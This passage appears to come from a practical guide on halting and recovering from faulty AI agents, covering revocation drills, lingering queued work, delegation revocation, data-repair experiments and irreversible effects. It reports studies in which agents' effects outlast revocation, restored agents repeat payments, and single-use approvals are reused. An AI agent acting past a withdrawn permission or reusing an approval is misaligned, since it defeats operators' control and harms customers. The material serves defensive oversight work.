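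Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case where revocation succeeds by every usual sign but the agent's effects continue. An agent puts a message in a queue and reserves something with a provider. The operator then cancels the task and gets a success reply, revokes the token, and sees the agent's program exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker on another machine turns the reservation into a booking.

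Each of the operator's observations was correct but limited:

| Observation | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges a cancellation | It received or attempted the cancellation | The underlying task and anything it started |
| The agent's program exits | That program has ended | Remote tasks, schedules, webhooks and other credentials |
| The server revokes the token | The server no longer accepts that token, subject to any delay | Accepted work, cached permissions and credentials obtained with the token |

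A tester can plant work in flight shortly before giving the order. Each item should carry a serial number and do something harmless.

| Type | What to plant | What to check after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | A bulk update of 200 invented records | The job's final status and the number of records that changed |
| Schedule | An email to an address the firm owns, due in 30 minutes | The list of scheduled messages, and the inbox after the due time |
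| Webhook | A rule that adds a note elsewhere when a record changes | Whether the rule still exists and whether new notes appear |
| Delegated agent | A numbered task for a helper agent | The helper's task list, its credentials and any later writes |

Deleting today's queued message achieves little if a recurring rule adds another tomorrow. The tester should therefore also look for rules, timers and automatic retries that the agent created, and for saved instructions that another agent might follow.

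Stopping the agent can also trigger new activity. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Somebody has to disable that task before halting the agent, or have a trusted replacement send the signal if the service must keep running. Lu recommends recording everything an agent starts or delegates in a place the agent can't alter, and having a separate checker look for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access after the shutdown. In an emergency, the check should follow the stop rather than delay it.

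#### Three possible verdicts

Zhu and Wang use "quiescent" for the state in which a withdrawn permission can no longer cause new changes. Their method gives one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** complete evidence shows that nothing relying on the withdrawn permission can cause a new change, and every change a service accepted before it began blocking is accounted for.
- **Not quiescent:** the tester has found something that can still act or has acted too late, such as a queued task or a write that got past the block.
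- **Indeterminate:** the tester knows of no live item, but some of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

Waiting alone does not show that the agent's effects have stopped. If the customer database has no page that lists queued jobs, an hour without changes may mean the queue is empty or the next job runs at midnight. The firm can ask the provider whether any jobs remain queued, or find out whether the service enforces an expiry time on them. If neither settles the question, the firm should record the result as indeterminate and treat the test as unfinished.

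Checking every queue separately may miss a message in transit. One service can report an empty outgoing queue just after sending the message, while the next reports an empty incoming queue just before receiving it. In a small test, the tester can solve this problem by giving each item a serial number. If they planted 40 items, the test isn't finished until they can say whether the service completed each one, rejected it or let it expire.

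The most dependable protection is for the service to check permissions at the moment a change would take effect and reject anything that relies on the withdrawn permission. Zhu and Wang call this a fence. In their simulations, a change that the agent had already scheduled still took effect in both runs that used only cancellation, and in the one run where they withdrew the permission but the service had no fence. With the fence, the service rejected the change in both runs. Because they used a simulated service and no outside providers, the results explain how a fence works but don't show which real products have one. A buyer could ask a provider whether it checks permissions again when a scheduled job runs, and then test the answer with a scheduled email.

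Quiescence covers only the withdrawn permission, so other agents with their own permissions may keep working.

#### What resumes after reconnection

Some work pauses when access is revoked and resumes when access is restored. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud services and personal devices, reports a small test of this. In six runs, the researchers replaced an Android device's credential on the server while a command was waiting. The device stopped synchronising and the command stayed queued. In all six runs, the original command ran after they paired the device again.

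Running queued work when an agent is reconnected is useful if a delivery failed because of a faulty credential, but if the agent caused damage, the queued work could repeat it. The operator should list and clear this work before reconnecting the agent. In the rehearsal, the tester should leave one harmless numbered command in the queue to find out whether it runs.

### Revoking one delegation without stopping shared work

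Agents that share a helper create a further problem. Suppose the invented firm later adds an invoicing agent, and both it and the support agent send work to an address-checking agent. If the support agent goes wrong, the firm wants to stop everything it delegated without stopping the invoices.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes two ways revocation can fail. Over-revocation happens when a system revokes the support agent's delegation and everything below it, which would also disable the address checker even though the invoicing agent still authorises it. Under-revocation happens when the address checker has passed some work to an agent at another company, and the firm's own system can't see that agent or revoke its permission.

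Their rule is to remove authority only from agents that have no other valid source of it. In mathematical terms, let *G* be the network of delegations, *e* the delegation to be revoked, and reach(*G*) the set of agents with at least one valid chain of permission from a trusted source. The agents that should lose authority are

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*).

In the example, the address checker is in both sets, so it keeps its authority. If the invoicing agent had never used the checker, the checker would appear only in the first set and lose its authority.

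Liu and colleagues replayed workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. They selected 320 cases in which a shared agent lost one delegation but still had another. Their rule preserved the agent in all 320 cases, while revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation disabled it every time. Because they wrote the workflows themselves and chose cases with a shared agent, the figures illustrate how the rules differ but not how often the difference matters in practice.

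The rule is easy to misapply when an organisation revokes several delegations at once. Suppose the support agent and the invoicing agent both malfunction, and the organisation revokes both of their delegations to the address checker. Neither revocation alone should disable the checker, because the other delegation would still authorise it. A system that evaluates each revocation separately and combines the results will therefore leave the checker enabled. It must remove both delegations first, then check which agents still have authority. In random networks with many shared agents, combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled groups of revocations.

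The shared agent can keep running without finishing the revoked agent's tasks. Zhu and Wang require a fresh authorisation before existing work can continue under another permission, because otherwise the withdrawn permission would remain in effect under a different name. The firm can test this by giving the address checker one numbered task from each agent and then revoking only the support agent's delegation. Only the invoicing task should finish.

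The rule also assumes that either agent's permission is enough. If the firm required both agents to approve a task, withdrawing one approval should stop it.

### The invented firm's drill

The hypothetical 40-person firm runs its first drill on a weekday morning. Its agent adds 30 numbered notes a minute to fake customer records. All the times below are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent schedules an email to an address the firm owns |
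| 09:58 | The agent obtains a new access token, valid for 60 minutes |
| 10:00 | The manager tells the support lead to stop the agent |
| 10:04 | The support lead revokes the agent's access |
| 10:05 | The script receives its first refusal |
| 10:16 | The customer database accepts its last write |
| 10:30 | The scheduled email arrives |
| 11:20 | The tester stops the script after more than an hour of refusals |

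The support lead took 4 minutes to act, and the revocation window was 12 minutes. The agent could therefore have made up to

30 × (4 + 12) = 480 changes

after the order to stop. Of these, 120 fall before the revocation and 360 after it. If the tester had stopped at the first refusal, they would have recorded a window of one minute and a total of 150.

The number of changes may be below 480, because the database refused some requests between 10:05 and 10:16. The serial numbers will give the exact count. The firm should still plan for 480, since an agent that quickly retries each refused write could get close to that total. The figure also excludes changes made before the order, which would add another 600 if nobody noticed a fault for 20 minutes.

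The token's expiry time helps to interpret the 12 minutes. This token was valid until 10:58, so something other than expiry ended its access at 10:16. If the token had been due to expire at 10:16, the revocation might have had no effect.

An email the agent had scheduled went out 26 minutes after the firm revoked the agent's access, so the mailbox was not quiescent. The firm adds a step to its instructions: after revoking access, the operator deletes any scheduled messages the agent created. The database result remains indeterminate even though an hour passed without another write, because the vendor can't show whether any bulk jobs are waiting.

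The timings suggest that shortening the revocation window would help most. Cutting it from 12 minutes to one would have reduced the total by 330, compared with 90 if the support lead had acted in one minute instead of four. The firm can't make the vendor's servers faster, but it can tell the operator to halt the agent before revoking its access, and it can ask the vendor to limit the agent's rate at the service.

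One drill is not enough to rely on. The firm repeats the drill with the deputy on duty, once outside office hours, and with the agent connected from each place it will run. It plans with the longest window it has seen, plus a margin. Before the next drill starts, the firm sets the largest number of changes it will accept. That number depends on how many records the firm can repair in a day, which it has not yet measured.

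## Rehearsing recovery: restoring data without losing later work

Once an agent's effects have stopped, somebody has to repair what it changed. On a test account with little other activity, restoring an old copy may be enough. In a working organisation, people and other systems keep using the data between the mistake and the repair, and restoring an old copy loses the work they did in that time. A repair therefore has to remove the mistake and keep the later work. Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking these separately, because some repairs in their experiments removed the mistake but lost later work.

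### How long recovery may take and how much work it may lose

Organisations usually set two targets for recovery. The recovery time objective is the longest they are willing to wait after a failure before they have usable data again. The recovery point objective is how much recent work they are willing to lose, measured as a length of time. If a firm backs up its database at 2 a.m. every day and loses the database at 3 p.m., it loses 13 hours of work. It can't meet a recovery point objective of one hour, however quickly it restores the backup.

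A rehearsal shows whether the organisation can meet its targets. Timing should start when somebody reports the fault, because finding the right person can take longer than restoring the data, as it did at PocketOS.

The recovery point objective suits disasters that destroy data, where all the lost work dates from before the failure. An agent's mistake usually leaves the system running, so people keep adding work afterwards, and restoring an old copy removes that later work too. If an agent starts entering wrong phone numbers at 10:00 and the firm restores the 02:00 backup at 16:00, it loses 14 hours of everyone's changes, including six hours of work done after the mistake began.

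### Running the test

The test account needs records with different histories, because a repair that works for one kind can damage another. The tester writes down the correct result for each kind before the test begins.

| What happens to the record | Correct result after the repair |
|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | The starting values |
| Only a colleague edits it | The colleague's values |
| The agent makes a correct change | The agent's value |
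| The agent makes a wrong change | The starting value |
| The agent changes the same field wrongly twice | The starting value, not the first wrong one |
| The agent makes a wrong change, then a colleague edits another field | The starting value in one field and the colleague's in the other |
| The agent makes a wrong change, then a colleague corrects the same field | The colleague's value |
| The agent creates an unwanted record, then a colleague adds a note to it | A person decides what to do with the record, and the note survives |

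The test then runs like this:

1. **Record the starting state.** The tester exports the data, then prepares a second file with the expected final state.
2. **Let the agent make known wrong changes.** The tester gives it a list of wrong phone numbers to enter, mixed with some correct ones. The agent should use its ordinary connection, so that its changes appear in the logs as they would in a real incident.
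3. **Have a colleague make legitimate changes.** If the agent acts on behalf of an employee, some of these changes should come from that employee's own account.
4. **Stop the agent** and confirm that its effects have ended, because a late write could overwrite a repair.
5. **Identify the agent's changes from the logs.** Whoever does this shouldn't see the tester's list. Afterwards the tester counts the changes they missed and the colleague's changes they wrongly blamed on the agent.
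6. **Save the current state.** If the repair goes wrong, this copy is the only one that includes the later work.
7. **Repair a few records, check them, then repair the rest.**
8. **Compare every record with the expected state,** including those that nobody was supposed to touch.
9. **Note the times** of the report, the start of the repair, the last correction and the end of the comparison.

The tester also has to decide beforehand which differences count. For example, a "last modified" date will differ after any repair, so a comparison that includes it will produce thousands of harmless mismatches. Waghmare and Sufi decided which differences counted for each of their tests. They considered a database restored if its structure and rows matched, even if the file on disk was laid out differently.

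If you skip the second file in step 1 and only compare the result with the starting state, a repair that destroyed a colleague's work can still pass.

### Experiments with files, Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a private text file. The first restored a saved copy of the whole file. The second did the same, but only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the current file with how it was before and just after the agent's edit, to remove only the agent's changes. They tried each method on four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings.

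| What happened after the agent's edit | Whole-file copy | Copy only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored the file | Restored the file | Restored the file |
| Someone edited a separate paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file for a person | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| Someone edited the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file for a person | Left the file for a person |

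All four versions gave the same result in every case, so restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one. The merge undid the agent's change and kept the later edit when the two were in separate paragraphs. Otherwise it stopped without losing anything. The agent's mistake is then still in the file, so recovery is incomplete until a person finishes the repair.

The Git experiments show how an undo command can remove the wrong change. Git saves work as a series of commits, and a "soft reset" can move a project back one commit without changing the files on disk. This worked in both trials where the agent's commit was the newest. When a contributor had added another commit afterwards, the same command removed the contributor's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's work could be recovered because the file was still on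 disk, but the agent's mistake remained. In both trials that included a check that the newest commit was the agent's, the undo stopped safely.

The undo also failed if the agent had committed while someone was partway through merging two lines of work. During a merge, Git keeps three files that record what is being merged, the commit message and the type of merge. After the agent's commit, the reset restored the project's history, staged changes and working files, but not these three files. Git would then treat the next commit as an ordinary one and not record that it combined two lines of work. A tester who compared only the visible files would have missed this.

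Tests on SQLite, a small database, showed most clearly that comparing a repaired database with its starting state can mislead a tester. In one test, the agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its starting state exactly in both trials, so the comparison would have passed a repair that destroyed data. In another test, the agent changed one row and somebody later edited a different one. The repair correctly restored the row the agent had changed and kept the later edit, but it would have failed the comparison because the database no longer matched its starting state.

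That successful repair was a conditional update, which writes the old value back only if the row still holds what the agent wrote. When someone had already changed the same row, the update matched nothing and left the newer value in place. The old value has to come from a copy saved before the agent's change. The database's ROLLBACK command couldn't restore it because the agent's tool made each change permanent before replying, so there was no open transaction to cancel.

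Whether data can be recovered can also depend on the steps a person takes. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text, as an agent using a browser might. Reopening the closed tab recovered text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Opening the page's address again recovered nothing in any of the three browsers unless the page itself had stored the draft. An unsaved draft in a rich-text editor was lost either way. The written recovery instructions should name the exact steps and, if a browser is involved, which one.

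These small, deliberately chosen tests show how a repair can fail, but they don't estimate how often real repairs do. Waghmare and Sufi wrote the recovery scripts themselves, so an organisation can't assume that its own software includes a merge or a conditional update. The later edits in their tests always finished before the repair began, but in an office, a colleague may save a record between a script's check and its write. A true conditional update keeps the script from overwriting that edit because the database checks and writes in one step. If the service doesn't offer one, the organisation can block editing while the script runs.

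### Four ways to repair the data

| Method | What it does | What happens to later work | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backup restoration | Replaces everything with an older copy | Loses all of it, including work the agent never touched | The data is gone or damage is everywhere |
| Version history | Returns one document or record to an earlier version | Loses later edits to that item | Few items, with no later edits |
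| Selective reversal | Writes back only the values the agent changed | Survives if the script checks for it | Many small changes with a reliable log |
| Compensating steps | Takes a further action for each of the agent's actions | Usually survives, but steps that relied on the mistake need attention | Linked actions, such as bookings and orders |

An organisation can combine these methods. If the customer database keeps no history, for example, the repairer can restore last night's backup to a separate location, read the old phone numbers from it and write only those back to the live database. This avoids overwriting anyone's work. Legitimate changes made after the backup but before the agent's mistake will still be missing, so the recovery point objective matters for this method too.

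#### Compensating steps in reverse order

Compensation as a recovery method comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses the problem of long operations that tie up a database while shorter ones wait. It proposes splitting a long operation into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, so that other people's work can run between them. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions amend the ones that did.

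Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to groups of AI agents. If *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the steps and *C*₁ to *C*ₙ their compensations, undoing a whole saga follows the sequence

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, *C*ₙ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

If step *T*ⱼ fails, it has nothing to undo, so compensation starts with the step before it and works back to the first.

Undoing changes in reverse order matters whenever one step builds on another. Suppose an agent changes the last four digits of a phone number from 0417 to 1111, and then to 2222. Undoing the later change first restores 1111 and then 0417, which is correct. Undoing the earlier change first restores 0417 and then 1111, so the record ends up wrong even though every undo succeeded. Similarly, if the agent creates a folder and moves files into it, deleting the folder before moving the files back may delete the files too.

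Compensating for an operation requires a detailed record of it. Chang and Geng's system stores each operation's inputs, outputs, time and status, along with the steps that depend on it and whatever its compensation will require. For a change to a customer's phone number, the record needs at least the customer's identifier, the old and new numbers, the time and the agent's identity. Dependent steps are easy to forget. If a colleague tried the wrong number and then marked the customer as unreachable, restoring the right number still leaves the customer wrongly marked as unreachable.

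In tests from March 2025, Chang and Geng gave their system planning problems, such as rearranging a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a delayed flight. The tests show whether agents could keep track of constraints when plans changed, but provide little evidence about repairing an organisation's data.

#### Whether the agent can repair its own mistakes

An agent may fail to undo its own changes, even though it has the tools and perhaps a memory of the task. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) had agents book flights for three people one at a time and rigged the third booking to fail. The agent then had to cancel the first two. Neither an ordinary agent nor one whose instructions explained how to recover left the system clean in any of three runs. SagaLLM succeeded once, and Perera and colleagues' own software succeeded twice. Their software logs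 every tool call outside the model and works back through the log, looking up a matching "cancel" for each "book".

Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code to run it. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model. Their follow-up with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, is more worrying because all four approaches failed all three runs. Current models may do better, but the organisation would have to show that in a rehearsal. Letting the agent attempt the repair also means giving back the access it has just lost.

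If Perera and colleagues' software finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That default would be dangerous in an office. Emails can't be unsent, so those an agent sent could be left out of the recovery plan. Waghmare and Sufi's default, which treats an unclassified tool as irreversible, is safer.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds recovery into an agent system that fixes faults in cloud services. The system runs commands in batches of at most 20. Before each batch it records the current state, and afterwards it calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. If the score has risen or the service has crashed, a separate undo agent reverses the batch, starting with the newest action. In one example, a bad software update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it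 back to 15. The system refuses any action that can't be undone, or converts it into one that can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Converting deletions into moves is worth copying wherever a service allows it. The rest of the design requires that only one agent write at a time, which few offices can ensure, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for simultaneous changes. A severity score would also miss most clerical mistakes. A wrong phone number triggers no alert, and Perera and colleagues' software, which normally starts a rollback after an error, wouldn't react to it either unless a developer had written a specific check, so recovery would have to wait until a person noticed the mistake.

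Little of this research comes from live use. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found only one study with production evidence for agent applications. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It calls rollback "the rarest capability" and found more work on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering it.

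Ding and colleagues also point out that a data repair can miss the agent's memory. An agent that has saved a mistaken rule, such as "phone numbers in this database need a leading zero", will apply it again after the restart. The repairer should inspect or clear whatever the agent stored during the incident, and the tester can check this by giving the restarted agent one similar task.

### Why recoveries fail

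#### The backup doesn't work

In October 2026 a Swedish television series lost its finished edit a few weeks before its premiere. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) repeated the newspaper's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, disputed the agent's role from the start. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement.

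On the evidence so far, this was not an agent incident, but it is still useful here because the recovery failed for a reason unrelated to who deleted the files. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) quotes TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, as saying that the big problem was a backup that didn't work. The newest usable copy dated from before the editing began. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

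The tester should restore a backup to a separate location, open several items and count the rest, rather than rely only on the backup program's "completed" message.

#### The agent can delete the backup

A backup doesn't protect data if the same credential can damage the data and delete the backup, which at first seemed to be what happened at PocketOS. In the test account, the tester should use the agent's credential to try to delete a backup, empty the recycle bin, shorten the retention period and turn off version history. All four attempts should fail. If any succeeds, the organisation needs a backup under a different account that the agent can't reach.

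#### The logs don't separate the agent from its user

An agent that acts on behalf of an employee may appear in the logs under that employee's name. If Maria's agent changed 480 phone numbers on a morning when Maria also changed 20, the record history may show 500 changes by Maria. Reversing all of them would undo her 20 legitimate changes. Some mistakes would remain if staff reversed only the changes that look wrong, because many wrong phone numbers look normal.

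The tester should look for another field that distinguishes the agent's changes from others made through the same account, such as the name of the connecting application or a session number. The agent product's own log can also help, if the agent can't alter it. Where the two logs differ, the service's log is better evidence of what changed, and the agent's of who changed it. If neither log identifies the agent's changes, the organisation can give the agent its own account, but this will only distinguish future changes.

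#### The retention period has ended

Recycle bins and version histories keep data for limited periods that vary widely. If an agent deletes a Railway volume at six on a Friday evening, the 48-hour undo period ends at six on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. Microsoft's 30-day limit for restoring a deleted agent blueprint would cover a weekend but be too short for a mistake found in a quarterly review.

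Each limit must also leave enough time to arrange a repair after somebody notices the mistake. Documentation gives the standard limit, but the plan, an administrator's setting or a full quota may shorten it. The tester can check by trying to restore an item that is almost as old as the limit. In a new test account, this means creating an item now and scheduling the restore for later. Waghmare and Sufi did not test expired retention, so even their successful recoveries depended on the old version still existing.

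#### The repairer lacks permission

Somebody who can see an old value may not be allowed to write it back. The problem often appears only after revocation. A repair script that uses the agent's credential stops working when that credential is revoked. If the operator disabled an employee's account to stop the agent, that employee can't help with the repair. The organisation should prepare a separate repair credential, keep it disabled and practise enabling it.

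Repairs made with that credential shouldn't trigger other automations unnecessarily. At the hypothetical firm, restoring 480 old email addresses would send 480 automatic confirmations to customers who knew nothing about the mistake. The repairer should turn off such notices first, and check that any systems that copied the wrong values also receive the right ones.

### The invented firm's repair of 480 records

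Judging by the revocation drill, the hypothetical firm's agent could make up to 480 changes after the order to stop. To test whether it can repair that many, the firm now lets the agent enter a wrong phone number in 480 different records in a sandbox with 12,000 invented customers. This takes the agent 16 minutes. All the figures here are invented.

The firm wants to know what happens if nobody starts the repair for three working days. Its staff normally edit about 300 customer records a day, or 900 in three days. The agent damaged 480 records, 4% of the total, so about 36 of the 900 edits should fall on damaged records. Colleagues therefore edit 900 different records in the sandbox, including 36 that the agent damaged.

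Restoring the backup from before the fault would remove all 480 mistakes and all 900 edits. If staff could remember every edit, re-entering them at two minutes each would take 30 hours.

Instead, the firm uses a script that reverses a change only if nobody has edited the record since. Let *N* be the number of damaged records, *k* the number that someone edited later, *v* the records the script repairs per minute and *m* the minutes a person needs for each of the others. The working time is

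(*N* − *k*) ÷ *v* + *k* × *m*.

The script repairs 100 records a minute, so the 444 records without later edits take about 5 minutes. A person needs two minutes for each of the 36 with later edits, or 72 minutes. The whole repair takes about 77 minutes, nearly all of it spent on those 36 records, which are 7.5% of the total. Doubling the script's speed would save little more than two minutes. Starting the repair a day earlier would leave 12 fewer records for a person to repair and save 24 minutes.

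The firm could also make the script more precise by using a conditional update. Of the 36 later edits, 27 changed something other than the phone number, so the script could safely restore the number in those records and keep the colleague's edit. A person would then repair the other nine. Someone should still read the 27, in case a colleague wrote "number doesn't work, send a letter" because of the agent's mistake. At 20 seconds each, that takes nine minutes, and the total falls to about 32 minutes.

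The final comparison covers all 12,000 records. The 480 records should have the right phone numbers, which for a few means the number a colleague entered later. The other 864 edits should be intact, and the remaining records should be unchanged. If any of these remaining records has changed, the firm has to find out why before it uses the script on live data.

The firm can now estimate the largest mistake it could repair in a working day, which is its recovery time objective. With the simpler script and 7.5% of records needing a person, each damaged record takes an average of

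0.925 ÷ 100 + 0.075 × 2 ≈ 0.16 minutes.

With the script, one employee with seven hours available could repair about 2,600 records. At 30 changes a minute, the agent would need about 87 minutes to damage that many. If the firm takes 20 minutes to notice a fault and another 16 to stop its effects, the agent can make 1,080 changes, which would take just under three hours to repair. Without the script, the same employee could repair only 210 records in a day, and the agent could damage that many in seven minutes.

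The estimate of 2,600 depends on the script keeping up 100 records a minute for much longer than it did in the test, so the firm should repeat the rehearsal with 2,600 damaged records before relying on the estimate.

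## Actions that cannot be undone

A script can restore 480 phone numbers, but it can't undo a call that a courier has already made to one of the wrong ones. That call is an external effect, a consequence outside the organisation's control. Restoring data changes only the organisation's own copy, not what people outside have received or the results of anything they did because of it.

The problem is older than AI agents. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email store that an administrator could rewind after a mistake, such as a badly configured spam filter. The system logged users' requests. To undo a mistake, it returned all the stored data to an earlier state, the administrator fixed the fault, and the system replayed the logged requests so that nobody lost the mail that had arrived since. But the replay could contradict what people had already seen. If the corrected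 filter removed a message that somebody had read before the rewind, that message would vanish from their inbox.

Brown and Patterson compare this to the paradoxes in time-travel stories. They ignored differences that nobody had seen, since these were usually benefits of the repair. When a user had seen the old version, the system mostly left an apology and explanation in the mailbox. A user might also have acted on the old version, for example by deleting a message because of what it said. If the replay changed that message's text, the system would typically cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

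Senders outside the organisation were harder to deal with. If the store had wrongly rejected a message and told the sender, the replay could not deliver it, because nobody knew what the sender had done in response. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final rejection, typically by four hours, to give the administrator time to fix the fault. The system immediately told the sender that delivery had failed and that it would keep trying.

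### Four kinds of external effect

#### A message someone has read

Whether a sender can recall an email depends mainly on where it went. In Microsoft 365, recall deletes a message from colleagues' mailboxes, by default even if they have read it, and keeps trying for up to 24 hours. The message can be up to a year old by default, but administrators can set any limit from five minutes to ten years. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* lists copies that recall can't remove, including those that a recipient forwarded by hand.

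Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) describes a new feature for recalling email sent to other organisations, scheduled for release in August and September. The receiving organisation has to switch the feature on and add the sender's organisation to a list. Senders still can't recall a message sent to a Gmail or Proton address, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026). Email from a support mailbox goes mostly to customers, few of whom will have set this up, so the firm should assume that it can't recall those messages.

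Gmail's "Undo" button works for only five seconds after sending by default, according to Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023). The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* says there is no way to recall the message after the button expires.

The usual way to compensate for a mistaken message is to send a correction, which helps if it arrives before the reader acts. The reader still knows what the first message said. Even a successful recall needs an explanation, because a colleague who has acted on a message will be confused when it disappears.

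#### A file shared with outsiders

The owner of a shared file can withdraw the link or the guest's permission at any time, but this doesn't affect copies already downloaded. To prevent outsiders from seeing the contents, the owner has to withdraw access before any of them opens the file, which may happen seconds after the invitation arrives. The service's access log may show whether anyone has opened it. Before relying on an empty log, the tester should open a shared test file from outside and check that the log records the visit.

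If an agent sends someone a file containing personal details or passwords, the organisation can ask the recipient to delete it, warn the people whose details it contained, and replace the passwords. Replacing a password makes the old one useless, but there is no similar remedy for a customer's home address or medical history. The organisation also can't check whether a recipient who promises to delete the file has done so.

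#### A payment or an order

Many card payments have two stages. Authorisation reserves the money and capture takes it. Before capture, the seller can cancel the payment and release the money. Afterwards the seller has to make a refund, which may take days to arrive, and the payment company may keep its fee. Waghmare and Sufi caution that having a refund function does not show that all the consequences are limited. A refund doesn't cover the loss to a customer whose rent payment failed because the money was missing.

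If a support agent refunds the wrong customer, the firm may have to ask that customer to return the money. An order is usually easy to cancel until the supplier dispatches the goods. After that, the firm depends on the supplier's returns policy, and custom-made goods may have no resale value.

#### A change that starts another organisation's process

Suppose an agent enters a wrong delivery address, and the courier's system collects new addresses at five each afternoon to print labels. Until five, restoring the address is enough. After that, the firm has to ask the courier to redirect the parcel, and the courier decides whether to do so and what to charge. If the parcel has already arrived, a stranger has the goods and the customer's name.

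The firm's own records can look correct while this happens. Restoring the address may send the courier a second change without withdrawing the first. Lu similarly notes that shutting an agent down can't necessarily reverse a change to another organisation's system. The inventory of the agent's actions should therefore include each outside organisation's cut-off time and the contact details of someone there who can stop the process.

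### An agent that repeats a payment

Restoring the agent itself can cause new external effects. Many agent products save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's working state that it can return to after a crash. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe what can go wrong when a user asks an agent to send Bob $500:

1. The agent generates a reference number, and the bank makes the transfer.
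2. A receipt service sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent.
3. The agent software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer.
4. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it generates a new reference number and pays again.

Banks use the reference number to recognise a repeated request. An ordinary program would normally send the same number again, but a language model writes the request again from scratch, so the number may change. This can happen even at the setting meant to make the model's output repeatable, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. If the number changes, the bank treats the repeated request as a new payment. The recipient, Bob, then receives $1,000 in total, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records.

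In *ACRFence*, Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring a checkpoint makes an agent repeat an irreversible action it has already completed. They used Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and simulated outside services. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. This is good evidence that the restoration caused the duplicates, but it doesn't show how often they occur in practice, because the researchers placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action. They also collected user reports of related faults in 12 agent frameworks, including emails sent twice and repeated charges. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which measures how five frameworks behave when they resume, treats the *ACRFence* results as a proof of concept.

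Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let it reuse an approval. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and somebody restores the agent to a point just before it used the approval. Zheng and colleagues found that the approval worked again in both attempts when the service checked only that it was genuine. A service that kept its own list of used approvals refused it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports getting two payments from one approval in a LangGraph workflow.

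Wu and colleagues also describe an agent that requests a new credential but crashes before recording it. After the agent is restored, it requests a second credential and uses that one. The first remains valid, but the agent has no record of it. An operator who revoked every credential on the firm's list would miss the first one, so the operator should also check the list held by the service that issued the credentials.

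Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restoration, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent repeated an earlier payment, it would receive the original reply and no money would move. They had not yet built this system, and the second model could misjudge a call.

A simpler precaution is to have ordinary software create the reference from fixed details, for example "refund-order-1042", so that a repeated request carries the same reference. This works only if the payment service checks references and still has the earlier one on file. A legitimate second refund on the same order would need a different reference. Before restarting a restored agent, the operator should also compare its unfinished tasks with the payment service's records.

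### Moving the point of no return

An organisation can often delay an agent's external effects long enough for someone to stop them, or limit how many the agent can cause.

| Control | What it does | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | A person sends every message | Somebody has to read each draft | The agent's permission also allows sending |
| Delayed outbox | Messages wait before leaving | Every reply arrives later | The agent uses a route without the delay, or nobody deletes the bad messages in time |
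| Soft deletion | Deleted items go to a recycle bin | Unwanted personal data stays longer | The agent can empty the bin |
| Authorisation before capture | Reserves a customer's money without taking it | The customer can't spend it, and staff have to capture it before the authorisation expires | Capture happens automatically, or the agent can trigger it |
| Caps on number and value | Limit the total damage | Legitimate work stops at the cap | Many small payments add up, or each session has its own cap |
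| Approval for each action | A person decides beforehand | Staff time and attention | People approve without reading, or an old approval works twice |

Telling an agent to write only drafts doesn't prevent it from sending them. Google describes Gmail's "gmail.compose" permission as "Manage drafts and send emails", and lists no permission for managing drafts alone. To enforce the limit, a firm could keep the Gmail credential in a separate program that offers the agent only a "save draft" function. The tester should then try to send a message with every credential the agent can reach.

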